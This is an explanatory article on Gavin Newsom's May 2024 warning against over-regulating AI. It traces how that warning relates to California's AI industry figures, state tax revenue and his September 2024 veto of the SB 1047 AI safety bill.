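# Gavin Newsom's May 2024 warning against over-regulating AI

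## The summit of 29 May 2024 and what Newsom said

On 29 May 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, warned that his state could put itself "in a perilous position" if it over-regulated artificial intelligence. He was speaking at the Joint California Summit on Generative AI, a one-day conference in San Francisco that his own administration ran with two universities. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code, as ChatGPT does. The state Legislature was then considering many AI bills. The most disputed, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it four months later, on 29 September, and his May warning has since been treated as an early sign of the veto.

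Newsom, a Democrat, served on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors and then as the city's mayor before becoming governor in 2019. *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2024) traced his ties to technology executives back to the boom of the 1990s. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will succeed him in January 2027, according to *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026). *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety* (Curi, 2026) described Newsom as a presumptive presidential candidate.

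Once both houses of the Legislature have passed a bill, a California governor can sign it or veto it. If the governor does neither by the deadline, which was 30 September for the 2024 bills, the bill becomes law anyway under what Fortune (2024) called the state's "pocket signature" rule. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, though the *Los Angeles Times*, in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), noted that this would be unusual. The governor's opinion of a bill can therefore decide its fate, so legislators had reason to listen closely to anything Newsom said about regulation in the spring of 2024.

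### The executive order behind the summit

The summit came out of an executive order that Newsom signed on 6 September 2023. The order, which needed no vote, applied to the agencies under his authority and placed no duties on AI companies. In the text, published by the state as *Executive order*, Newsom gave the agencies 60 days to report on promising uses of GenAI in government and on the risks. He also told them to write purchasing guidelines, build test environments for pilot projects and train state employees.

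In the sixth item, Newsom told his business-development office, GO-Biz, to consult the Government Operations Agency and seek a partnership with UC Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). Together they were to hold a summit in 2024 on how GenAI was affecting California and its workforce.

In the order, which he signed eight months before the summit, Newsom also acknowledged some of the grimmer scenarios for AI. He called in the preamble for "measured guardrails" against dangers ranging from bioterrorism and cyberattacks to disinformation and discrimination. He also ordered a joint analysis of how GenAI might threaten the state's energy infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties. His public comments were more balanced. "We're neither frozen by the fears nor hypnotized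 by the upside," he said in the announcement, *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* (2023).

### The day at the Commonwealth Club

The summit ran from nine to five on a Wednesday, with a live stream. More than 100 people came to the Commonwealth Club, a public-affairs forum in San Francisco, according to Stanford HAI's *Governor Newsom Convenes GenAI Leaders for Landmark Summit* (2024). Panels covered the future of work, how AI might help against climate change, and the infrastructure this would need.

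Most of the 31 speakers and panelists named on Stanford HAI's page for the *Joint California Summit on Generative AI* were state officials, academics or people from foundations and nonprofits. Only two were listed with a post at a technology company: Louis Stewart of the chipmaker Nvidia and Matei Zaharia, chief technology officer of the data company Databricks, who also teaches at Berkeley. Sara Flocks represented the California Labor Federation, which was backing one of the AI bills then before the Legislature. The seed money came from two individual donors and the McGovern Foundation, according to Stanford HAI's event page (2024). No legislators were on the speakers' list, but several attended, according to the Courthouse News report *California governor holds 'fireside chat' about AI*.

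Newsom talked for about an hour with two computer scientists: Jennifer Chayes, dean of the Berkeley college that co-hosted the event, and Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford HAI, whom journalists often call the "godmother" of AI. Both were broadly optimistic. Chayes thought GenAI could be "a great democratizer" if communities used it on their own problems and tested it as they went, with a human always involved. She also wanted it to be open source, so that anyone could inspect and use the code. Li thought talk of human extinction was closer to science fiction than to reality, and she named disinformation, bias and privacy as the "much more real problems".

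The mood changed when Newsom asked whether AI could make 2024 the year of the last free and fair election. Chayes said she believed it could. Li agreed that the threat to democracy was real and said public education was essential to meeting it. She added that educating the public about social media had gone badly.

Courthouse News reported that Li also singled out a bill in the Legislature that would regulate AI by model size, covering models that used more than a certain amount of computing power. She worried that this might hurt smaller developers while protecting the big technology companies. The report did not name the bill, but the description fits SB 1047. Newsom, who would have to decide on that bill, therefore heard one of the field's best-known researchers object to it at his own summit, on the same day he warned against over-regulation. None of the accounts connects her objection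 to his warning, and it is unclear which came first.

The accounts also differ on who interviewed whom. Courthouse News described Newsom as "moderating". After the veto, White and Korte (2024) wrote in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* that Li had "interviewed Newsom on stage earlier this year", most likely referring to this talk. Both descriptions could be partly right, since Newsom questioned the two scientists but also spoke at some length about immigration, universities and California's lead in AI, as an interviewee would. The difference matters a little because Newsom may have chosen to raise the subject of regulation himself, or he may only have been trying to get past a question about it.

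### The wording of the warning

Jeremy B. White, a Politico reporter who covered the summit, gives the fullest version of Newsom's warning. *Gavin Newsom warns against perils of over-regulating AI* (White, 2024) quotes him as saying, "If we over-regulate, if we overindulge, if we chase the shiny object ..." Just before that quote, White reports Newsom saying that he did not want to "cede this space" to other states or countries.

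Courthouse News independently reported the sentence about ceding the space as part of the talk with Li and Chayes, so Newsom probably gave the warning there too. This is not certain, because White put "Newsom said" between the two sentences, and reporters often join remarks that way when a speaker made them minutes apart.

A second version of the quotation differs by one word. Newsom warns against chasing "a shiny object" in a summary of a 444-word article about the same remarks. The summary came from AutoTL;DR, a program that posted summaries of news articles on the discussion network Lemmy, and it doesn't give the article's title or publisher. The article's writer may have listened to the event and heard "a", or may have miscopied Politico's quotation.

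"The shiny object" sounds like a particular thing the audience would recognise, whereas "a shiny object" is closer to a general remark about distraction. The state's recording of the event would show which word Newsom used and what he had been talking about just before. The governor's office pointed readers to the recording at the end of its release, *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit* (2024). In the written record, White's version is better attested because it comes from a named reporter at a named outlet.

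### What the "shiny object" might have been

In everyday American English, a "shiny object" is something new and eye-catching that distracts from what matters. Newsom did not explain what he had in mind in any of the published accounts.

He may have meant the technology itself. AI was the shiny new thing in California in 2024, and his phrase from the previous September, "hypnotized by the upside", expresses much the same worry. On this reading, he was warning that the state could go wrong either by regulating too much or by falling for the hype. "Overindulge" would fit, since a government can indulge an industry. But the neighbouring sentence about other states and countries counts against this reading, because a state is more likely to lose the industry to its rivals through burdensome rules than by pursuing AI too eagerly. If the two sentences did belong together, regulation is the more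 natural target of all three verbs.

That suggests a fashionable bill, or the fashion for AI bills in general. A week after the talk, *AI Summit*, an article in the government technology trade publication GovTech, reported that Newsom spoke of gaps in state and federal legislators' knowledge. He said some 20 AI bills were moving through the Legislature, each with its own intent and ramifications, and that their authors understood the subject to varying degrees. Those concerns could well have led him to accuse colleagues of chasing shiny objects, but he did not apply the phrase to any bill by name.

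The third candidate is the most dramatic class of risk, such as AI-assisted weapons or human extinction, which can draw attention away from less dramatic harms like bias in hiring. Li made nearly the same argument on the same stage. Newsom's own record doesn't fit it well. He had listed bioterrorism in his executive order, and he asked the most alarming question in the reports of the talk, the one about the last free election.

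The record does not show whether the phrase refers to the technology, the bills or the dramatic risks. A complaint about legislation seems most likely, given the sentence White printed beside it, but it would be a mistake to treat the phrase as a veiled reference to SB 1047. "Over-regulate" is the only part of the warning with a clear meaning.

### What the short quotation leaves out

Newsom also said several things that day that were more sympathetic to regulation, and White included some of them in the same article. Well-known figures in the field, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, had been urging caution. Newsom treated this as a reason to think differently about AI than about earlier technologies. When the people who invented a technology were asking for help and for regulation, he said, "that's a different environment." This was a real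 concession from a politician with long ties to the technology industry, though he didn't commit to any action.

White reported that Newsom seemed open to curbs on deceptive campaign videos and images. Newsom recounted a conversation with someone who feared that AI would undermine open elections, and said he had "personal reasons to believe that's legit", mentioning faked voices, videos and bots. Between these remarks and his question to Chayes and Li, he showed more feeling about the danger to elections than about any other AI danger that day. When he warned against over-regulating, he did not seem to mean rules on election deepfakes.

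Newsom sounds less certain in GovTech's report. "How the hell do we stay on top of this?" he asked. He also said, "We don't want to screw this up, but we don't want it to screw ..." If "this" means the state's position in AI, the first half of that sentence repeats his warning more bluntly. In the second half, he acknowledges that doing too little could also go badly. Nguyễn (2024), in the Associated Press report *California's push for measures targeting AI discrimination and deepfakes*, similarly quoted Newsom as saying that California wanted "to dominate this space", and then that it felt "a deep sense of responsibility to get this right".

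White wrote that Newsom had avoided taking a public position on the pending AI bills and that he deflected a question about "a fiercely contested safety testing measure", almost certainly SB 1047, which later became central to the debate. Newsom passed up a chance to criticise that bill, which complicates reading his warning as a verdict on it. But governors commonly keep quiet about bills that have not reached them, so his silence is weak evidence either way.

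### How the press took it

White wrote in his opening sentence that Newsom was "sending a signal to Democratic lawmakers", who were advancing dozens of AI bills. He connected the remark to the governor's long record of siding with the technology industry in disputes with legislators and unions. White's inference was reasonable given what Newsom had said and the governor's power over the bills, but White quoted nothing in which Newsom himself described the remark as a signal.

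The article that AutoTL;DR condensed has a similar conclusion, that Newsom wanted legislators to know he appreciated their efforts but worried about heavy-handed laws. The trade site PYMNTS repeated the warning in White's exact wording, along with the remark about inventors who ask for regulation. These repetitions add little evidence of what Newsom said. The warning reached a wider public largely through one reporter's notes, along with his interpretation.

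Much of the other coverage passed over the warning. Courthouse News focused on the exchange about elections. GovTech did not quote the warning, and neither did the local outlet HeySoCal, whose article, *Gov. Newsom hosts AI summit in San Francisco*, relied mostly on official statements. The governor's office also left it out of its release, using a quotation about California's "commitment to innovation" instead. In the Associated Press story, Newsom even comes across as a would-be regulator. Nguyễn wrote that he had promoted California as both an early adopter and a regulator of AI, and noted that his administration was considering rules against AI discrimination in hiring. Most of the story covered the bills, including one that would let the attorney general fine companies $10,000 per violation over biased decision-making systems and another that would ban deceptive election deepfakes in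 the 120 days before a vote.

By June, the warning had become a standard way to describe Newsom's position. Pluribus News quoted the phrase "put ourselves in a perilous position" directly under the headline of *Calif. lawmakers advance AI regulations despite Newsom's innovation concerns*. Citing the government-affairs firm MultiState, the article reported that at least 17 AI proposals had passed one house before a May cutoff, closer to Newsom's "some 20" than to White's "dozens". Those bills were then in the second house, where policy committees had until 3 July to finish with them.

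## Newsom's case about California's AI industry

Newsom's warning rested on an economic argument that he and his staff had been making for months. California leads in AI, which brings the state tax revenue and talented people. Other states and countries want the same things, and they could take the industry away if California makes AI too hard or too expensive to build. Newsom did not present the argument in this order at the summit, but he or his staff made each point around that time.

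Newsom also said he hoped to avoid having to "cede this space" to other states and countries, Courthouse News reported. He wanted an environment where success in AI was inevitable, which meant continuing to draw people from around the world to California's universities and community colleges. He said those institutions thrived in a diverse culture, and he credited the same strength with leading Elon Musk to take a risk on electric vehicles in the state.

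Musk was an awkward example because his car company, Tesla, had moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021. The move supports Newsom's fear that a company can grow in California and then leave. But no AI bill would have had much effect on the state's universities or culture, and the more California's lead depends on them, the less a safety law should threaten it.

According to White, Newsom's deputy chief of staff, Jason Elliott, had said earlier that day, "We will not be in first place forever unless we defend that position," and added that part of the defence was working with companies headquartered in the state. Elliott had used similar language six months before, when Bloomberg Law's *California Will Temper AI Policy by Studying Industry Impact* (2023) reported him saying that Newsom would weigh the economic harm of AI bills case by case.

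Newsom was most explicit about cause and effect in a September 2024 interview with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* quotes him as saying that signing "the wrong bills over the course of a few years" could seriously damage the state's competitive strength. So he was worried about laws piling up as well as about any single bill. This makes his claim harder to test, since he could be right even if no one law caused a visible exodus.

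### Where the figures come from

In its release on the summit, the California Governor's Office counted 35 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California. On the day of the veto, its release *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) put the number at 32. The office named no source either time. The drop probably came from switching to a newer edition of the same magazine list, rather than from companies leaving the state, which was a subject of debate.

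The list is the AI 50, which Forbes publishes every year. Axios, in *AI boom's big winners are all in four states* (2023), found 43 American companies on the 2023 edition, 35 of them in California and 20 in San Francisco. Newsom's office was using the number 35 by September 2023 and still used it at the summit, although Forbes had published its next edition in April 2024. The 32 matches a figure from the sponsors of SB 1047, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. On the day of the veto, they wrote in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that 32 of the "Forbes top 50 AI companies" were based in California.

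A company can drop off the Forbes AI 50 without relocating, because Forbes considers only privately owned companies and one that goes public no longer qualifies. The membership changes quickly. Aixploria, in *Forbes AI 50 2026* (2026), counted 20 newcomers among the 50 that year.

The AI 50 is also not quite a ranking of the world's leading AI companies. Forbes received about 1,900 submissions for the 2024 edition and judged them with an algorithm and panels, according to Data Phoenix's *Forbes released its sixth annual AI 50*. In *The AI 50 2024* (2024), Forbes disclosed that the venture capital firm Sequoia had helped create the list and had invested in some of the companies on it. Google, Meta, Nvidia and Apple cannot appear because they are publicly traded, so the claim by Newsom's office left out California's biggest AI companies. The office had corrected the description by March 2026,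 when its *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) claimed 33 of the top 50 "privately held" AI companies for California.

The other statistic in the summit release, that California had a quarter of AI patents and conference papers, is shakier. Newsom's office had made a fuller claim in September 2023, that the state had a quarter of all AI patents, conference papers and companies "globally". The likely source is a 2021 study by the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Axios, in *A massive regional gap is opening around AI* (2021), summarised the study as finding that the San Francisco Bay Area had one quarter of the same three items.

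But in *The geography of AI*, Brookings compared only metropolitan areas in the United States. The 25% was the Bay Area's share of the American total, as BioscienceLA's *In the US, the AI Industry Risks Becoming Winner-Take-Most* made clear. If this was the source, Newsom's office made two errors. It gave the Bay Area's share as the whole state's, which is too low for California, and it presented an American share as a global one, which is almost certainly too high. The office was still using the figure in March 2026, when the study was nearly five years old.

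The first step of Newsom's argument still holds, because California was far ahead of every other state by any of these counts. The figures are much weaker evidence of its lead over other countries, which he had also mentioned.

### How far the budget depends on technology

California raises most of its money from personal income tax. In *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office, the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, expected the tax to bring in $152.4 billion in the 2025–26 fiscal year, or about 63% of total revenues of $243.8 billion. It expected corporation tax, the second-largest source, to bring in $45.3 billion.

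It has also tried to measure one way the technology industry adds to income tax revenue. Large technology companies pay their employees partly in shares. When an employee comes to own the shares outright, the state taxes their value that day as ordinary income, and the employer usually sells some to cover the tax. A rise in Nvidia's share price can therefore bring the state more money even if Nvidia hires no one and raises no salaries.

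In November 2023 the Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that this stock pay accounted for 6% of income tax withholding. Its estimate for the first half of 2024 was about 10%, according to *California Economy and Taxes*, the office's article series. So the state was becoming more dependent on these companies around the time of Newsom's warning. In December 2025 the office still put the share at about 10%, or roughly $10 billion a year.

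The $10 billion is about 7% of income tax and 4% of all revenue for 2025–26. The industry's full contribution is larger, because the estimate leaves out taxes on ordinary salaries and on profits from selling shares, as well as the companies' own taxes. The analysts also suspected that the stock market was lifting other withholding in ways they could not trace. Chas Alamo, the analyst behind the estimate, told CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom that covers state government, that the boost from stock pay came from "a relatively small number of employees".

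Newsom was right that the state relies heavily on the industry. Yu (2026) reported in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* that Newsom's last budget, signed in June 2026, depended largely on revenue from the AI boom to put off major cuts to health care.

But a fall in share prices is a greater danger to this money than regulation. In *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office forecast a deficit of $2 billion at the end of 2027–28, with larger ones to follow. If the AI boom proved to be a bubble and burst, the annual deficits would exceed $30 billion. Share prices could fall that far for reasons unrelated to state law, even if no company left California.

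### Whether strict rules would drive companies away

People dispute the last step of the argument. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, made the industry's case in a letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, on 21 August 2024, and sent Newsom a copy. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) predicted that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to "leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". It also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman, who saw a real risk that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California".

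The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had told Wiener earlier that month that the bill would hinder investment. An investor's warning matters because a small start-up can relocate much more easily than Google.

The tax figures support a stronger case than the one the companies made. If a small number of employees produce $10 billion a year, California could lose a lot of money without losing the industry. Some of the best-paid people could move, or the next Nvidia could be built elsewhere. Kaitlyn Harger, an economist at Chamber of Progress, a think tank funded by the technology industry, told CalMatters that the state's "social safety net depends on a healthy tech industry".

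Wiener had a good answer to the threat of relocation. SB 1047 would have applied to any developer of a large enough model that did business in California, so OpenAI could not have avoided it by moving to Texas. He also complained that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. That was a little unfair, because OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing rules on national security risks, though most of its letter argued that Congress should regulate AI instead.

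His answer works less well for other kinds of law. A company could still refuse to release a model in California, as Lofgren suggested, although it would lose a very large market. Workplace rules can make it more expensive to employ people in the state. For example, SB 7, a 2025 bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required employers to notify workers before using automated systems in hiring and promotion, according to PYMNTS.

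The threats continued in 2025. Wong (2025), in *STATE YIELDS ON AI LAWS*, summarized the industry's message to California politicians as a threat to leave unless they backed down from restrictive AI regulation. Activists told her the tactic appeared to have worked, since some politicians had weakened or dropped safeguards. Newsom had also rejected a bill to restrict children's use of companion chatbots after technology companies fought it.

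Supporters of SB 1047 had drawn a similar conclusion a year earlier. In the sponsors' joint release, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the veto on the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". The economic warnings didn't persuade labour leaders either. *'Be on the right side of history'* (Johnson, 2026) reported that in February 2026 Lorena Gonzalez, the head of the state's union federation, joined other labour advocates in pressing Newsom to take a stronger stand on AI.

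A company's threat to leave can be true even if it is also a lobbying tactic. But companies have good reason to exaggerate, because threatening to leave is much easier than leaving. Actual departures after the laws passed would be stronger evidence.

### What happened as the laws passed

Newsom signed 17 AI bills in the month before he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder successor. The industry showed few signs of leaving California over the same period. Aixploria found 33 California companies on the 2026 Forbes list, one more than in 2024.

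Investment is even more concentrated in the Bay Area, which received more than half of the world's venture capital for AI and machine-learning start-ups in 2024, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The Bay Area also took most of the American funding for AI start-ups between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025. In its 2025 follow-up study, *Mapping the AI economy*, Brookings still classed San Francisco and San Jose as the country's AI "superstars" but saw the industry beginning to spread to other regions.

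The case is weaker on jobs. California had 15.7% of American AI job postings in 2024, ahead of Texas with 8.8% and New York with 5.8%. But that is not far above the state's roughly 12% share of the country's population, and it is well below its share of AI investment. Brookings, in *New data shows that without intervention generative AI jobs will continue*, found that the Bay Area alone had nearly a quarter of generative AI postings in the year to July 2023. The two figures don't show a decline, because the 2024 figure covers all AI jobs and the Brookings figure covers only generative AI.

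Technology employment as a whole did fall. Between September 2024 and August 2025, the Bay Area lost 1.3% of its jobs in the information industry and 1.5% in professional and business services, according to a Bay Area Council Economic Institute analysis reported by CalMatters. The institute's director, Jeff Bellisario, said that AI was "not a job-gainer" on net. Some companies, including Salesforce, had mentioned AI as a factor in their layoffs. If AI is replacing some of these workers, the losses would have happened with or without new state laws and are poor evidence that regulation drove employers out.

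Together, the figures are evidence against the idea that any substantial AI law would quickly drive companies out of California. They are weaker evidence against Newsom's own warning, partly because most of the investment and job figures end before he signed SB 53, and he was talking about damage over several years.

The laws were also fairly gentle. CalMatters (2025) described that year's technology laws as often watered down, and Meta called SB 53 "a positive step" (Times of San Diego, 2025). Even *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, a free-market critique from the R Street Institute, judged most of the 2025 session's AI bills manageable for the industry. Newsom vetoed several of the bills that companies fought hardest, so it is unknown how companies would have responded to those bills as law.

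The AI boom also complicates the comparison. Investors were investing heavily in AI everywhere in these years, and California might have received even more money without the new laws, but no one can observe what would have happened. Researchers could make a better estimate by tracking the same measures in California and in states with fewer AI rules, before and after each law took effect. They would still struggle to count the founders who considered San Francisco but started their companies in Austin.

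## From the warning to the veto of SB 1047

On 21 May 2024, eight days before the summit, the state Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, so the bill was halfway through the Legislature when Newsom gave his warning. He did not have to decide on it for another four months. By then the bill was weaker and many more people opposed it.

### What SB 1047 would have required

In its final form, the bill covered AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. If a developer spent more than $10 million adapting one of these models, the bill covered the new version too. Such models mostly did not exist yet, according to Government Technology's *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*, a reprint of a *San Francisco Chronicle* report.

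SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a covered model. Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*, summarised critical harm as mass casualties or comparably grave harm to public safety. The bill's examples included biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

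Starting in 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The shutdown requirement covered only models the developer still controlled, not copies that other people had downloaded. If a developer skipped the required safety measures and its model then caused major harm, the state attorney general could have sued.

Wiener had softened the bill on 15 August, after months of criticism from the industry. KQED's *California Blinks* reported that he dropped the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened, and plans for a new oversight division. He also removed the penalty of perjury and replaced "reasonable assurance" with the easier standard of "reasonable care". Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, told KQED that the bill had become mostly symbolic.

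The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes by 30 to 9 the next day. Overriding a veto takes 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly and 27 in the 40-member Senate. The Senate vote was large enough, but the Assembly vote was six short, so Newsom could expect a veto to stand even if everyone who had backed the bill voted to override.

### From silence to Dreamforce

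Newsom revealed little about his position over the summer. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his office while the bill was moving through the Legislature. In August, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #78*, an issue of his AI newsletter, that the bill's fate would depend on Newsom and that "he's not telling". Newsom had three months after his May warning to ask for changes, so either he had not made up his mind or he preferred not to negotiate.

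Newsom finally spoke about the bill at length on 17 September, at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco. His interviewer was Marc Benioff, who is the godfather of Newsom's oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times. During the interview Newsom signed several bills against deceptive election deepfakes and admitted that doing so was a bit of a "stunt". He called the bills he signed that day "surgical" and contrasted them with SB 1047.

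Newsom's main worry about SB 1047 was its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community" (Lazzaro, 2024, *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills*). Many start-ups built their products on Meta's free open-source models and feared that a court might hold them liable for what others did with their work.

Newsom also asked which risks of AI were "demonstrable" and which were "hypothetical". The deepfake bills dealt with something that had already happened. He said a doctored video of Kamala Harris, which Elon Musk had shared, prompted him to sign them. SB 1047 was about disasters that had not happened, so by this test it was always going to look worse than the bills he was signing, whatever its other merits.

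He also repeated the economic argument from May, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). But he told the same audience that he felt a responsibility to address the "more extreme concerns" about AI, and that this was "a difficult place to land". According to CBS News, he also said California had to lead on AI rules because the federal government had not acted.

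Newsom said he was undecided. He had listened backstage to two leading AI figures argue over the bill, and he recalled going back and forth between "absolutely" and "absolutely not". In an interview with the Los Angeles Times that month, he said that the decision on a bill like this depended on "who the last person on the call was". That remark was unflattering to him, which makes his claim to be undecided a little easier to believe, although governors have good reason to seem open-minded while both sides are lobbying them.

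### The veto message compared with the warning

Newsom (2024) explained the veto in a letter to the Senate on 29 September. He began with California's lead in AI, which in May had been his reason for not over-regulating. This time he connected that lead with a "responsibility to regulate this industry", and he did not mention rival states or countries.

His main objection was that the bill used size to decide which models to regulate. Because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, he argued, it could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This objection does not appear in the reports of his May warning. Li had criticised size thresholds on stage that day, but she was worried about the burden on smaller developers. Meeting Newsom's objection would add to that burden, since the law would also have to cover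 dangerous small models.

He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model. It would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, he wrote, regardless of whether the setting was risky or the data sensitive. This resembles his May warning about over-regulation but is more specific. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied that it did not regulate functions. He said it required a model to be safe to release, and a developer who met that test would comply with the bill.

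So Newsom wanted rules that covered more sizes of model but fewer uses. This confused some early readers of the letter. In the comments on the Manifold forecasting question *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, one user thought Newsom was asking for a stronger law and another thought he wanted a weaker one, until they agreed that he was asking for both.

Newsom's other objection was that SB 1047 did not rest on "empirical evidence and science". He wrote that state rules on catastrophic risk might well be justified, but that they needed that basis. This continues the distinction he had drawn at Dreamforce between demonstrable and hypothetical risks. The link to his May warning is weaker, because he had questioned then how well legislators understood AI, but the reports do not mention him asking for a particular kind of evidence.

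The veto message echoes the May warning most clearly in two short passages about innovation. Newsom feared "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", and near the end he warned against "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology". He did not repeat his worry about open source, which had been his most prominent complaint twelve days earlier.

He also conceded to Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, although requiring them was the core of the bill he was vetoing.

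### Did the warning foreshadow the veto?

Many people said afterwards that they had expected the veto, but they were vague about which of Newsom's remarks had led them to expect it. In *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, White and Korte called the veto one of his "least surprising moves of the year" and noted that he regularly warned against over-regulation. They did not quote the May warning, even though White had reported it himself.

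Pluribus News, in *Newsom vetoes major AI safety bill*, described the veto as "anticipated" and mentioned Newsom's earlier wariness of AI legislation. SiliconANGLE (2024) was more specific about timing, reporting that he had "for months warned" against laws that would restrict AI innovation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Sad times for AI safety*, wrote of "clear prior indications" without giving an example. These accounts are consistent with a link between the veto and the May remark, but none of them explicitly makes that link.

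Newsom's record partly supports it. In 2023 he vetoed a bill from the Teamsters union that would have required a human operator in self-driving vehicles weighing over 10,000 pounds. The union tried again in 2024, and he announced his second veto the day before he vetoed SB 1047. He had sided with the technology industry on a major safety bill before the summit, and he did so twice more after it. But anyone who knew about the first truck veto could have guessed in May, even without the warning, that he might veto SB 1047.

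Newsom also signed many AI bills. The California Governor's Office release on the day of the veto gives a total of 17 for the previous 30 days but lists 18. Most of them regulated particular uses of AI, such as sexual deepfakes, copies of actors' voices and decisions by health insurers, but one required developers to publish summaries of their training data. Within weeks, a federal judge blocked one of the election deepfake laws as too broad, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*.

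Besides SB 1047, MultiState listed four vetoes: two of bills on autonomous vehicles and two of bills that would have made it harder for government agencies to use AI. Counting the bills on the official list of those signed, Newsom vetoed five of 23, or about 22%. He vetoes roughly 15% of all the bills that reach him, so AI bills did only slightly worse than others. As a forecast about AI bills in general, the May warning would have been wrong most of the time. It works better as a forecast about broad bills that the industry strongly opposed, but Newsom did not make that distinction in May.

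### What forecasters expected

Prediction markets give a rough idea of how much people learned from his remarks at the time. On Polymarket, traders buy shares that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 46 cents implies a chance of about 46%. Mowshowitz noted that the price for SB 1047 becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on 17 September, the day of the Dreamforce interview. The market was fairly small, with 519 traders and a total volume of $554,000, according to the data site Struct.

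Other forecasts from around 20 September were similar. On Manifold, where people mostly bet with play money, *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* showed a 77% chance that he would veto the bill, a 17% chance that he would sign it, and a 6% chance that he would let it become law without his signature. A separate Manifold question showed a 75% chance of a veto.

Even before Dreamforce, then, traders thought a veto about as likely as not, far above the usual 15%. A 15% chance is odds of 15 to 85, and a 50% chance is even odds. To move from the first to the second, a forecaster needs evidence that is 85/15, or nearly six, times as likely if the governor is going to veto the bill as if he is going to sign it.

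The May warning can't have been strong evidence that Newsom would veto SB 1047. He said such things regularly, including in a year when he signed 18 AI bills, so he might well have said the same before signing this one. If we guess that he was twice as likely to give the warning before a veto as before a signing, it would raise the chance of a veto from 15% to about 26%. The opposition that followed was probably stronger evidence, especially when Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed a bill by a fellow San Francisco Democrat.

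By the same arithmetic, the fall on Polymarket on 17 September implies that the evidence behind it was about three and a half times as likely if Newsom was going to veto the bill as if he was going to sign it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticised the bill, thought even this fall was too small. He wrote that after the "chilling effect" remark, the veto was obvious to anyone paying attention. The speech containing that remark is the best candidate for one that foreshadowed the veto.

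Prices from just before and after 29 May would test the warning's effect more directly, but they would be hard to interpret. The bill still had to pass the Assembly, so a bet on it becoming law depended partly on what legislators would do. Polymarket's terms describe the bill as already before the Assembly, so its market opened after the Senate vote of 21 May and perhaps after the summit.

### Rival explanations of the veto

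Whether the warning was a true sign of the veto also depends on why Newsom vetoed the bill, and many people did not believe his stated reason, that it covered only large models. Mowshowitz was sure that a bill that also covered small models would have been more likely to be vetoed. MultiState found the size argument "puzzling" because there had been no reports of the governor raising it during months of negotiation. Mowshowitz offered three other explanations, which could all be true: Newsom was worried about the effect on industry and innovation, the industry had lobbied him successfully, or he was thinking of his presidential ambitions.

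Jim Wunderman, the head of the business group Bay Area Council, told White and Korte approvingly that Newsom was trying to push AI forward and that the bill "would have put the brakes on it". Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED that a veto may have seemed the safer choice because people in Sacramento could not predict what the bill would do and so many in the industry were calling it dangerous.

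Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blamed a "tech industry pressure campaign" for the veto. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers saw both lobbying and opposition from California's members of Congress as key factors. According to White and Korte, some of the lobbyists that opponents hired had ties to Newsom. The Los Angeles Times reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on state lobbying in the first half of 2024, but this covered dozens of bills besides SB 1047.

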